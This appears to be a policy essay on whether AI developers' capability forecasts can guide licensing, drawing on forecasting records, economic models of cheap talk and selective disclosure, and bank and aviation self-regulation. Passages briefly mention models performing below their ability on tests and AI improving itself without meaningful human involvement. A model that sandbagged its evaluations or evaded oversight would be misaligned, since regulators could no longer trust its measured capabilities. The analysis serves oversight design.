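The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists predicted scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they predicted the 80 per cent time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. This is the length of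 software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

A fourth set of predictions comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecaster | What they predicted | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
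| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
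| AI Futures Project | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

The LiveCodeBench forecast was off by years, but the jump in score came from only a few problems. The median expert, asked in late 2025, did not expect a score of 33 per cent until the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. A reader of the results pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so each one solved adds almost 7 points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each, three different problems in total.

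The time-horizon forecasts went out of date almost as fast. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year (3 hours) and was close to those of the experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours).

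Some earlier experts also underestimated AI progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts gave probabilities of only 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Superforecasters gave 9, 7 and 20 per cent, so their skill at forecasting world events evidently didn't carry over to AI benchmarks.

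*AI 2027*, by contrast, mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. In its main calculation, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, although OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The 65 per cent figure depends heavily on the scoring method. The group averaged by category because seven of its fifteen predictions concerned computing power; a plain average of all fifteen would have given 75 per cent. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in its originally published graph, which contained an error. If a licence condition depended on a forecast, the regulator and the developer would need to agree on the scoring method before the result was known.

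When a forecast underestimates a score, models also reach the forecast level earlier than expected. Cybench scores rose from 35 to 82 per cent over roughly a year. If the rise was steady, they passed the survey's forecast of 62 per cent about five months early. Five months could be most of the time a developer had set aside to improve its security.

### Forecasting dangerous thresholds

The AI Digest's survey also included questions much closer to what a licence would depend on. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models in four areas, under the version of its safety framework then in force. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65 per cent chance that the model autonomy level would do the same, and both rose. The median forecaster gave only a 30 per cent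 chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it rose too.

The Brier score, one way to score such answers, squares the gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The median forecasts on these three questions average 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50 per cent. Three questions are far too few to prove much, and events given a 30 per cent chance should happen fairly often. The reasons behind the low figure are more worrying. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters correctly doubted that models would devise new kinds of weapon, but they also doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with known ones, which would have been enough to raise the level.

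The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. The company wrote the thresholds, judged whether its models crossed them, and could remove a threshold while a forecast about it was still open.

Forecasts of distant milestones are harder to score, but they can change by decades within a few years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review by Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2020 forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, put a general AI system about fifty years away. By December 2024 the median forecast was 2031. In July 2026 Metaculus showed October 2032. The correct date is still unknown, but the 2020 estimate and the later ones can't all be close to it.

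Individual forecasters have also changed direction. The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened over 2025. Then, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from newly tested models and a revised version of METR's measurements. He defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly further. A median that moves by more than a year within three months is a weak basis for a licence condition that lasts several years, even if it is sensible to revise forecasts as evidence arrives.

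Regulators cannot yet rely on AI to make these forecasts either. Across sources, the models tested in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) could not beat a rule that repeated a run's last value.

### Developers' own forecasts

In March 2025, in its recommendations for the White House's AI action plan, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work independently for days or weeks. That period has begun but not ended, so the forecast is still open. It will be awkward to score because a model might outdo the best mathematicians and still make poor decisions in a biology laboratory, and nobody outside Anthropic is responsible for deciding whether that counts. Anthropic also gave no probability, so even a clear miss would be weak evidence about its calibration.

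OpenAI's best-known prediction was a target it set for itself. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026, and warned that it might fail completely. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met this target. It described a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

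OpenAI's claim may be fair, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI chose the target, defined it, made the measurements and announced the result. It could also direct staff and computing power towards meeting the deadline, which an outside forecaster can't do. Hitting the target is some evidence that OpenAI understands its own pace of progress, though much weaker than an independent test would be. The same is true of its August warning that its Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber risk, which OpenAI itself confirmed in September.

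Anthropic now publishes the R&D Automation Index, which could be used to check forecasts of this sort. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. Anthropic reports that the share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If it had forecast in February that the share would pass 25 per cent by autumn, its own models' ratings would have determined whether the forecast was correct, and the margin would have been one percentage point.

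Even independent testers can't always measure a model's capabilities reliably enough to check a forecast. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double about every four months, as Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this year.

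Suppose OpenAI had applied for a licence before training the model and had forecast a 20 per cent chance that its time horizon would exceed 40 hours. METR's lowest estimate puts the horizon well below 40 hours, and its other two put it far above. The regulator could not tell whether the model had passed the threshold, let alone whether 20 per cent had been a reasonable forecast. This problem is likely to be worst for the most capable models, because they outgrow the available tests.

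Outsiders occasionally score developers' predictions. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that collects public forecasts, includes one by Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. The post rates this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Because the forecast was a remark by the company's owner, it is weak evidence of how well xAI's researchers could predict a particular model's abilities.

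A regulator would want dozens of forecasts from one developer, each with a date and a probability, recorded before training and scored by someone else. No developer has a public record like that. The estimates that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must make could start such a record if the AI Office kept each version and compared it with the models that followed. Until then, a regulator can estimate roughly how accurate outside forecasters have been on public benchmarks, but not how often a developer's models cross a dangerous threshold when the developer has forecast a 10 per cent chance of it.

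## Why might a developer's forecast mislead the regulator?

A developer might lie about what its next model will be able to do. It could also mislead a regulator while telling the truth, by leaving out unwelcome results or choosing a convenient test. Or it could make an honest mistake that nobody else is in a position to notice. Regulators need to tell these apart because a fine can deter a lie but can't correct an error that the developer doesn't know about.

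Economists have explained in some detail how deliberate distortion would work. Hardly anyone has been able to observe it in frontier AI licensing, because no American or European regulator yet grants licences based on a forecast. The evidence for weak testing and honest oversights is better, and some of it comes from developers themselves.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. A capability forecast comes close to this when the developer supplies no data and faces no penalty for being wrong. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things. In their model, the speaker knows the exact value of some quantity but reveals only the range it falls in.

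Suppose a regulator is licensing a model whose danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows the figure. The regulator wants the strictness of the licence, measured on the same scale, to equal the danger. The developer wants it to be b lower than the danger, because safeguards cost money. Each side's loss is proportional to the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

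Suppose the regulator wants strictness to equal a model's danger, but the developer wants it 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed every forecast, a developer whose model has a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator could add 0.1 to every report, but then the developer would report 0.4 to get the same result, so an exact figure can never be credible.

A rougher report can be. Let the developer say only whether the danger is below or above some cut, c. If it says "below", the regulator chooses the middle of the lower range, c/2. If it says "above", the regulator chooses the middle of the upper range, (c + 1)/2. A developer whose model is exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two reports. If it preferred "below", developers with slightly more dangerous models would say "below" too, and the cut would no longer be at c. This developer wants a strictness of c − b, so that figure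 has to lie halfway between the two on offer:

c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2] = c/2 + ¼

Solving for the cut, c, gives c = ½ + 2b. If b is 0.1, the cut is at 0.7, and the regulator sets strictness at 0.35 when the developer reports a capability below the cut and 0.85 when it reports one above. A developer exactly at the cut wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both.

A third message wouldn't work. The same condition applies at every cut, and it makes each range shorter than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here. With three ranges, the middle one would have to be longer than 0.4 and the lowest longer than 0.8, which together exceed the whole scale. Even with two messages, the cut rises as b increases. When b reaches 0.25, the cut reaches 1, so every developer says "below" and the regulator learns nothing. It then sets strictness at 0.5 whatever the developer says.

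Rough talk is still useful when it is possible. With b at 0.1, it reduces the average gap between strictness and danger from 0.25 to 0.145, and the developer also does better on average than if the regulator had ignored the talk. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, both sides expect to do best with as many ranges as their disagreement allows, and that talk becomes more informative as their interests converge.

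The regulator in this example understands the developer's motives and allows for them, so it isn't fooled. But it loses detail about how dangerous each model is, so it applies the same strictness, 0.35, to a model with a danger of 0.69 as to one with a danger of 0.01.

The example also makes forecasts look more informative by treating too little strictness as no worse than too much. If too little were four times as bad for the regulator, it would set strictness four-fifths of the way up each range instead of in the middle, and the same steps would put the cut at 0.8 + 2b. With b at 0.1, the cut is at 1 and the developer can't convey anything. Regulators may therefore learn least from an unsupported forecast when they have the most to fear from lax rules.

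Nobody has measured b for an AI developer, and real forecasts are rarely pure cheap talk, because a regulator can compare them with the finished model and a developer caught lying would lose credibility. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this situation, in which a speaker can lie but lying has a downside. The cheap-talk model is most relevant to a bare assertion such as "this model will be weak". Such an assertion might deserve a reliance weight near 0 even if the developer knows exactly how dangerous its model will be.

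### What a developer leaves out

Developers will usually support a forecast with facts that a regulator can check, such as test results from smaller models. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied this situation in 1981, using models in which, as Kartik puts it, people can withhold information but can't lie. Under certain conditions, withholding information doesn't help them.

Suppose a test gives a danger score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the regulator knows that the developer has run it. If the regulator assumed that developers who didn't publish their scores averaged 3, those with a 1 or a 2 would publish. The remaining scores of 3, 4 and 5 average 4, so a developer with a 3 would publish as well. That leaves 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so a developer with a 4 would also publish, and any developer still silent must have a 5.

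This reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know whether a result exists. Suppose half of all developers haven't run the test. Those with scores of 1, 2 or 3 will still publish, but those with a 4 or a 5 can stay silent and pass for developers that have nothing to report. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 3.4, which is too low for every developer hiding a result. A general duty to disclose results could make things worse, because a developer can comply by not running the test. Requiring particular tests, or making developers register each test before they run it, would be safer.

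Anthropic's stock market flotation is a recent example of people trying to interpret missing information. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Some of the third-quarter figures were blank, and some readers suspected that Anthropic was hiding poor results. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* considered it plausible that the company just hadn't finished its quarterly accounts, and noted that a company wanting to delay the figures could have avoided mentioning September at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also doubted that Anthropic was hiding anything, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier.

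Anthropic filled in most of the blanks on 2 November. Its revenue had grown by about 45 per cent in three months, which Mowshowitz called disappointing by the company's own standards. Until then, readers could infer little from the blanks because they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had the numbers yet. Securities rules limited how long this uncertainty could last, because the June accounts would generally have become too old to use on 13 November. American law sets no similar deadline for a developer to reveal a worrying capability forecast before training.

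There is little evidence that developers disclose their forecasts selectively. OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-4 only alongside the outcomes, which gives a regulator reason to ask for all of a developer's forecasts but isn't evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

### Tests designed to win approval

A developer that reports every result can still choose which test to run. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed how someone could use that choice to persuade a decision-maker who understands the test perfectly.

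Suppose 100 developers each apply to license one model, and 72 of the models are safe and 28 are dangerous. The regulator can't tell which are which, and it approves a model only if the chance that it is safe is at least 90 per cent. Without a test, it would refuse them all. With a perfect test, it would approve only the 72 safe models. But the developers could get more approvals by designing a test that all 72 safe models and 8 of the dangerous ones pass. Of the 80 models that pass, 90 per cent are safe, so the regulator approves all 80.

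The regulator ends up no better off than if it had refused everyone, even though nobody has lied and it knows how often the test passes a dangerous model. A 90 per cent standard implies that approving one dangerous model does as much harm as approving nine safe ones does good, so the harm from the 8 dangerous models cancels out the benefit from the 72 safe ones.

Few developers could design a test this precisely, but they could get a similar result by choosing when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research as it goes along, with both sides seeing the results. If the applicant has only one chance to ask for approval, it applies as soon as the evidence is just good enough and gives up if the results become too discouraging. When research is free and delay does no harm, this produces Kamenica and Gentzkow's outcome,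 in which the regulator never rejects a good product but approves too many harmful ones.

A developer could base its forecast on small training runs, which cost little compared with training the full model. It could keep adding runs until the predicted capability fell just below the threshold, then submit the forecast. A regulator could judge the runs together if it saw them all, but from the final forecast alone it would not know how many less favourable versions came before. Henry and Ottaviani, in a 2014 draft, also consider applicants that withhold some of their results.

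In Henry and Ottaviani's model, when research is free, a regulator can avoid both kinds of mistake by committing to a demanding standard before the research starts. This is harder when research is expensive, because applicants give up on good products too early. The regulator should then set a more lenient standard than it would choose if it could keep asking for more evidence. Committing in advance leaves both the applicant and the regulator better off than letting the regulator decide as it goes along. When research costs or impatience are high enough, the two together may do even better if the applicant decides when the research is finished.

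That last result may not carry over to AI licensing, where most of the harm from a wrong approval could fall on people outside the process. It would carry over only if the regulator's losses in the model included all of that harm. The case for fixing the test and the standard in advance is stronger, though it too rests on theory and an analogy with drug approval.

### Control over the result

A developer can influence whether its own forecast comes true. It decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, which test to use, when to release the model and what counts as a new model.

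Weak elicitation can make a bad forecast look accurate. Suppose a developer's testers consistently draw out only half of a model's ability. Three generations of models that could score 20, 40 and 60 on a test of some dangerous skill would be recorded as scoring 10, 20 and 30. The developer extrapolates and forecasts a score of 40 for the next model, which could score 80. It then tests that model in the same way and records a 40. The forecast appears exactly right, and if the capability threshold is 50, the developer reports that its model is comfortably below it.

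Weak elicitation nearly always lowers test scores, so repeating the test won't reveal the error or average it out. A developer could build a long record of accurately forecasting these scores without learning what its models can do. The regulator would need to have someone else test the models harder, or at least specify how much effort the developer must put into testing.

Of the ways a forecast could mislead, inadequate testing has the most direct evidence in AI. Pimpale and colleagues found that better tools nearly doubled one model's programming score. But a regulator can't infer motive from a low score, because a developer that wanted to save money on testing would get the same score as one that wanted to avoid stricter rules. Models can also perform below their ability for reasons unrelated to the testers' effort, so even a diligent developer can get a score that is too low.

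A developer can also make a forecast come true by choosing when to release a model. If it forecasts that it will release no model above a capability threshold this year, it can keep its strongest model for internal use. The forecast would be correct, but the model could still be stolen.

Product names can also mislead a regulator. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes them as two variants of the same underlying model. Vetted organizations can use Mythos for cybersecurity and biomedical research. There are good safety reasons for restricting one variant, but a regulator might learn little about the underlying model from an accurate forecast about Fable 5.2. A forecast for a training licence should therefore cover the underlying model with its safeguards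 removed, whatever names the developer later sells it under.

A developer's control over the outcome can also help the regulator. If a developer forecasts that its model will score below a threshold, it can test the model during training and stop if the score gets too close. The forecast is then partly a promise, which the regulator can enforce by making the licence expire if the model reaches the threshold.

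### Honest mistakes

Developers may fail to notice how quickly their own technology is improving. On 2 November Anthropic added to the risks listed in its prospectus that it had previously been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its research, and that it might again notice them only after they had happened. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, translates the passage at length.

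A company has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the passage doesn't show how often this occurs. But Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, and it has no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing lapse. If the developer notices an acceleration late, a regulator that relies on its forecasts will learn of it even later.

A developer's forecast can also mislead the regulator by omitting a dangerous capability, even if it is right about every capability it covers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it makes judgement calls about whether models are safe to release, and can't guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

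Even unbiased forecasts can mislead the regulator if the developer uses them to choose which design to license. Suppose a developer is choosing between four designs for its next model. All four would score 50 on a danger test, but its forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it applies for a licence for the design with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about 40 on average. This is about 10 points too low, although nobody has tried to deceive the regulator. The regulator could correct for some of this error by asking to see the forecasts for the rejected designs. This is a statistical argument, and nobody has measured the effect in AI licensing.

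### What developers tell investors

Investors reward a developer for signs that its next model will be powerful, but a licensing regulator would respond to the same signs with stricter conditions. A developer that could speak to each privately would have reason to give investors a high forecast and the regulator a low one.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analyse statements that two audiences hear at once. In one example, a firm wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Neither has reason to believe what the firm tells it privately. But a public statement may be credible to both, because the firm is tempted to overstate its profits to the bond-raters and understate them to the union. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

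Here is how it might work for a developer, with invented payoffs:

| | If the model will be strong | If the model will be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from convincing investors that it will be strong | 10 | 3 |
| Gain from convincing the regulator that it will be weak | 6 | 5 |

In private, the developer would tell investors that its model will be strong and tell the regulator that it will be weak, whichever is true. In public, both hear the same forecast, and the developer does better by being honest. If the model will be strong, saying so is worth 10 to the developer and denying it is worth 6. If the model will be weak, saying so is worth 5 and denying it is worth 3.

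This depends on the developer gaining less from saying "strong" in public when the model will be weak, perhaps because investors would find out at release and sue. If the gain were 10 whether the model would be strong or weak, the developer would always say "strong" in public, and neither audience would learn anything.

Companies sometimes accept worse treatment from one audience to impress another. Farrell and Gibbons discuss American firms in the inflationary 1970s that were reluctant to abandon an accounting method, even though it raised their tax bills along with their reported profits. This puzzled economists, but it makes sense if the firms wanted the stock market to see high profits. A developer that had to give investors and the regulator the same forecast might similarly accept stricter licence conditions to impress investors.

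Publicity can also make people less candid. The writer of a reference may be less frank if the candidate will read it, and a developer might tell a regulator in confidence about a danger that it wouldn't mention in front of investors or hackers. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker with reason to be honest to each audience in private will also be honest in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that this doesn't always hold when there are three possible truths instead of two. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) offers some experimental support for the general idea. Adding a second audience changed what speakers communicated to the first, though the payoffs were nothing like those facing an AI company.

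Anthropic's offering shows how much investor money can be at stake. Observer reports that in November the company set a price range under which the share sale and a private placement would raise up to $90.4 billion in total. A licence would probably cost little by comparison, unless it threatened to delay an important model for a long time. Anthropic would then have an incentive to make high public forecasts whether or not they were true, so a high public forecast would be weaker evidence than if the incentives from investors and licensing kept each other in check.

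The prospectus contains high forecasts. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, quote its prediction that AI will change every sector of the economy more than industrialization or electricity did. The November amendment comes closer to a capability forecast. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". The forecast concerned future models and gave no date or probability. Anthropic said it had not found that any current model had crossed the threshold.

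The prospectus lists this forecast among the risks, but it could also attract investors. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus puts AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan, and IT之家 notes that sceptics might dismiss the warning as promotion. Anthropic has a commercial reason to mention the possibility and a legal reason to warn about it, and both favour a high forecast. Investors can sue over serious falsehoods in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a reason to be accurate. But Anthropic states on the cover, as such documents must, that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy.

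No licence application is available to show what Anthropic would tell a regulator, but its forecasts to policymakers have not been low. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was urging an industry-wide pause and warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, just as the company prepared to go public. That doesn't fit the simple story that developers play down their models to the authorities, but no licence depended on what Anthropic said, and investors could read the same statement. A confidential forecast that determined the conditions of a licence would be a better test. In Europe, the AI Office could already try something similar by comparing the forecast dates that signatories of the Code of Practice give it with what the same companies tell their shareholders.

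Comparing what a developer tells shareholders with what it tells the regulator will reveal contradictions only for capabilities that interest both audiences. Automated AI research is one, because it is commercially valuable and potentially dangerous. But a developer wouldn't advertise to shareholders that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. It could therefore tell them that its next model will be brilliant at programming and tell the regulator that the model will be poor at biology without contradicting itself.

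A prospectus is also a poor guide to danger more generally. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) adds that the company acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company wrote at length about the risks to shareholders and said little about the risks to everyone else. A regulator could use a prospectus to challenge a suspiciously low capability forecast, but it would still have to make its own assessment of the danger to the public.

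## What happened when other regulators relied on the firms they regulate?

For decades, regulators in other industries have relied on firms' own predictions. Banks have estimated how risky their loans are, Boeing has assessed the safety of its aircraft, and promoters of railways and roads have forecast costs and traffic. Researchers and official inquiries later compared many of these predictions with what happened. The worst errors mostly favoured whoever made the prediction.

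### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank funds its loans partly with capital, meaning its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Regulators set a minimum amount, usually following standards from the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and supervisors. Under the first Basel standard, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to an ordinary company, however risky the company was. The second standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with sophisticated systems use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

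The most important figure a bank supplied was the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A formula turned this into a capital requirement. A bank that put the probability at 0.38 per cent, for example, needed about €5.19 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending.

Supervisors checked the models. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before using it to calculate its required capital, and had to validate it every year after that. But once supervisors approved a model, its reliance weight was in effect 1, because the formula used the bank's forecast without adjustment.

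*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies the 45 German banks that adopted capital requirements based on their own default forecasts. Supervisors approved the banks' models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its forecasts and others whose requirements did not. The paper compares the two groups using almost 300,000 annual observations from 2008 to 2012.

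| | Loans whose capital depended on the bank's forecast | Loans still under the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate (smaller sample) | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' forecasts were too low for the loans on which a low forecast saved them capital, and somewhat too high for the others. The banks also charged more interest on the first group, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier.

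The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower. To rule this out, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one whose forecast affected its capital requirement and one whose forecast did not. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of defaulting in the next year, but the forecasts that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. Correcting for this gap would raise the requirement in the example above from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

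The errors were largest where they reduced required capital the most. Among the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest, the average forecast was 0.06 per cent and the actual default rate was 0.53 per cent, about nine times as high. Banks short of capital also forecast a lower chance of default for the same company than banks with plenty. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76 per cent for the unsecured part of these loans.

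Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their forecasts for existing borrowers, which supervisors would probably have noticed. The bias was worse in loans made after the new rules took effect. One innocent explanation is that a bank tends to win business from companies whose risk its model underestimates, much as a developer choosing the design with the lowest danger forecast tends to choose one whose danger it has underestimated. This may have happened, but it doesn't explain why the banks charged these borrowers higher interest.

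American data support the same conclusion. In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the forecasts of 15 very large banks that held shares in the same loans, using 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's default forecasts were 25 per cent below the median for the same loan, while another's were 69 per cent above it.

Banks with less capital tended to give the lower default forecasts. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its forecasts were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical forecast of 0.7 per cent. The relationship was weaker for loans to public companies, where more hard information is available and banks have less room for judgement. Plosser and Santos didn't check the forecasts against actual defaults, so they couldn't tell which banks were right. But a borrower's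 chance of default shouldn't depend on how much capital its lender has. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reached the same conclusion.

Supervisors missed the problem because they had to examine hundreds of models, looked at them one at a time, and couldn't see the interest rates on the loans, as Behn and colleagues point out. Banks also had little to fear from a poor forecast, since the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly. British energy regulators, by contrast, have used menus of contracts intended to reward companies for honest spending forecasts.

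### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much capital a bank could save by using its own models. Under its output floor, a bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula would give:

requirement = the larger of the model's result and 0.725 × the standard result

If the standard formula gives 100 and the bank's models give 40, the requirement is 72.5. If the models give 80, it is 80. A bank therefore gains nothing by lowering its models' result from 40 to 30, but it can still gain by lowering it from 90 to 80. The floor applies to the bank's total, so a very low estimate for one group of loans can still lower the requirement if the estimates for other loans are high enough.

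The floor works without anyone having to prove a particular estimate is biased, but a bank with unusually safe loans and unbiased models may have to hold more capital than it needs. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an article on Risk.net, the Basel Committee's figures implied that the floor would determine the capital requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028.

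The same reforms set a minimum for each default forecast, 0.05 per cent for a loan to a company. That minimum would have done little to correct the worst German errors, because the average forecast for the loans that banks rated safest was already 0.06 per cent.

The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the output floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, though some are phasing it in slowly. The EU has applied its version of the reforms since January 2025, but the floor won't apply in full there until 2032 (Mondaq, *Splintering of the International Capital Framework*). The UK published its final rules in January 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3*, 2026). The British floor should reach its full level by 2030 (Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel III*, 2025).

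The United States instead requires its largest banks to calculate their capital using both the standard formula and their own models, then use the more demanding result, according to *Capital Recalibration*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. A bank's model can therefore raise its requirement above the standard result but can't lower it. In March 2026, regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with a single standardized one (Orrick, 2026). The proposal would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk but still allow them for market risk. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that regulators rejected an output floor for market risk in the proposal. The rules were still not final on 1 December, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve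 expected to finish them shortly.

An AI regulator would find it much harder than a bank supervisor to detect biased forecasts. Suppose a bank forecasts a default rate of 0.06 per cent a year for 1,000 loans, and the true rate is 0.53 per cent. The bank should see about five defaults in a year, and if defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is only about 1 in 200. Suppose a developer forecasts that each of its next five models has a 1 per cent chance of crossing a dangerous capability threshold, and the true chance is 9 per cent. This error is proportionally about as large, but there is a 62 per cent chance that none of the models will cross the threshold and the forecasts will look accurate.

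A floor is useful in this situation because it doesn't require a record of past errors. An AI regulator could set a minimum level of security and testing that would apply however reassuring the forecast was. Setting the level would be harder than in banking, where regulators already had a standard formula and could set the floor at 72.5 per cent of its result. An AI regulator would have to start with a much cruder measure, such as the amount of computation used in training.

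### Boeing's safety assessments

The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* is modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification process. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, and the law allows it to authorize a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked under this arrangement, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that ending the arrangement would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

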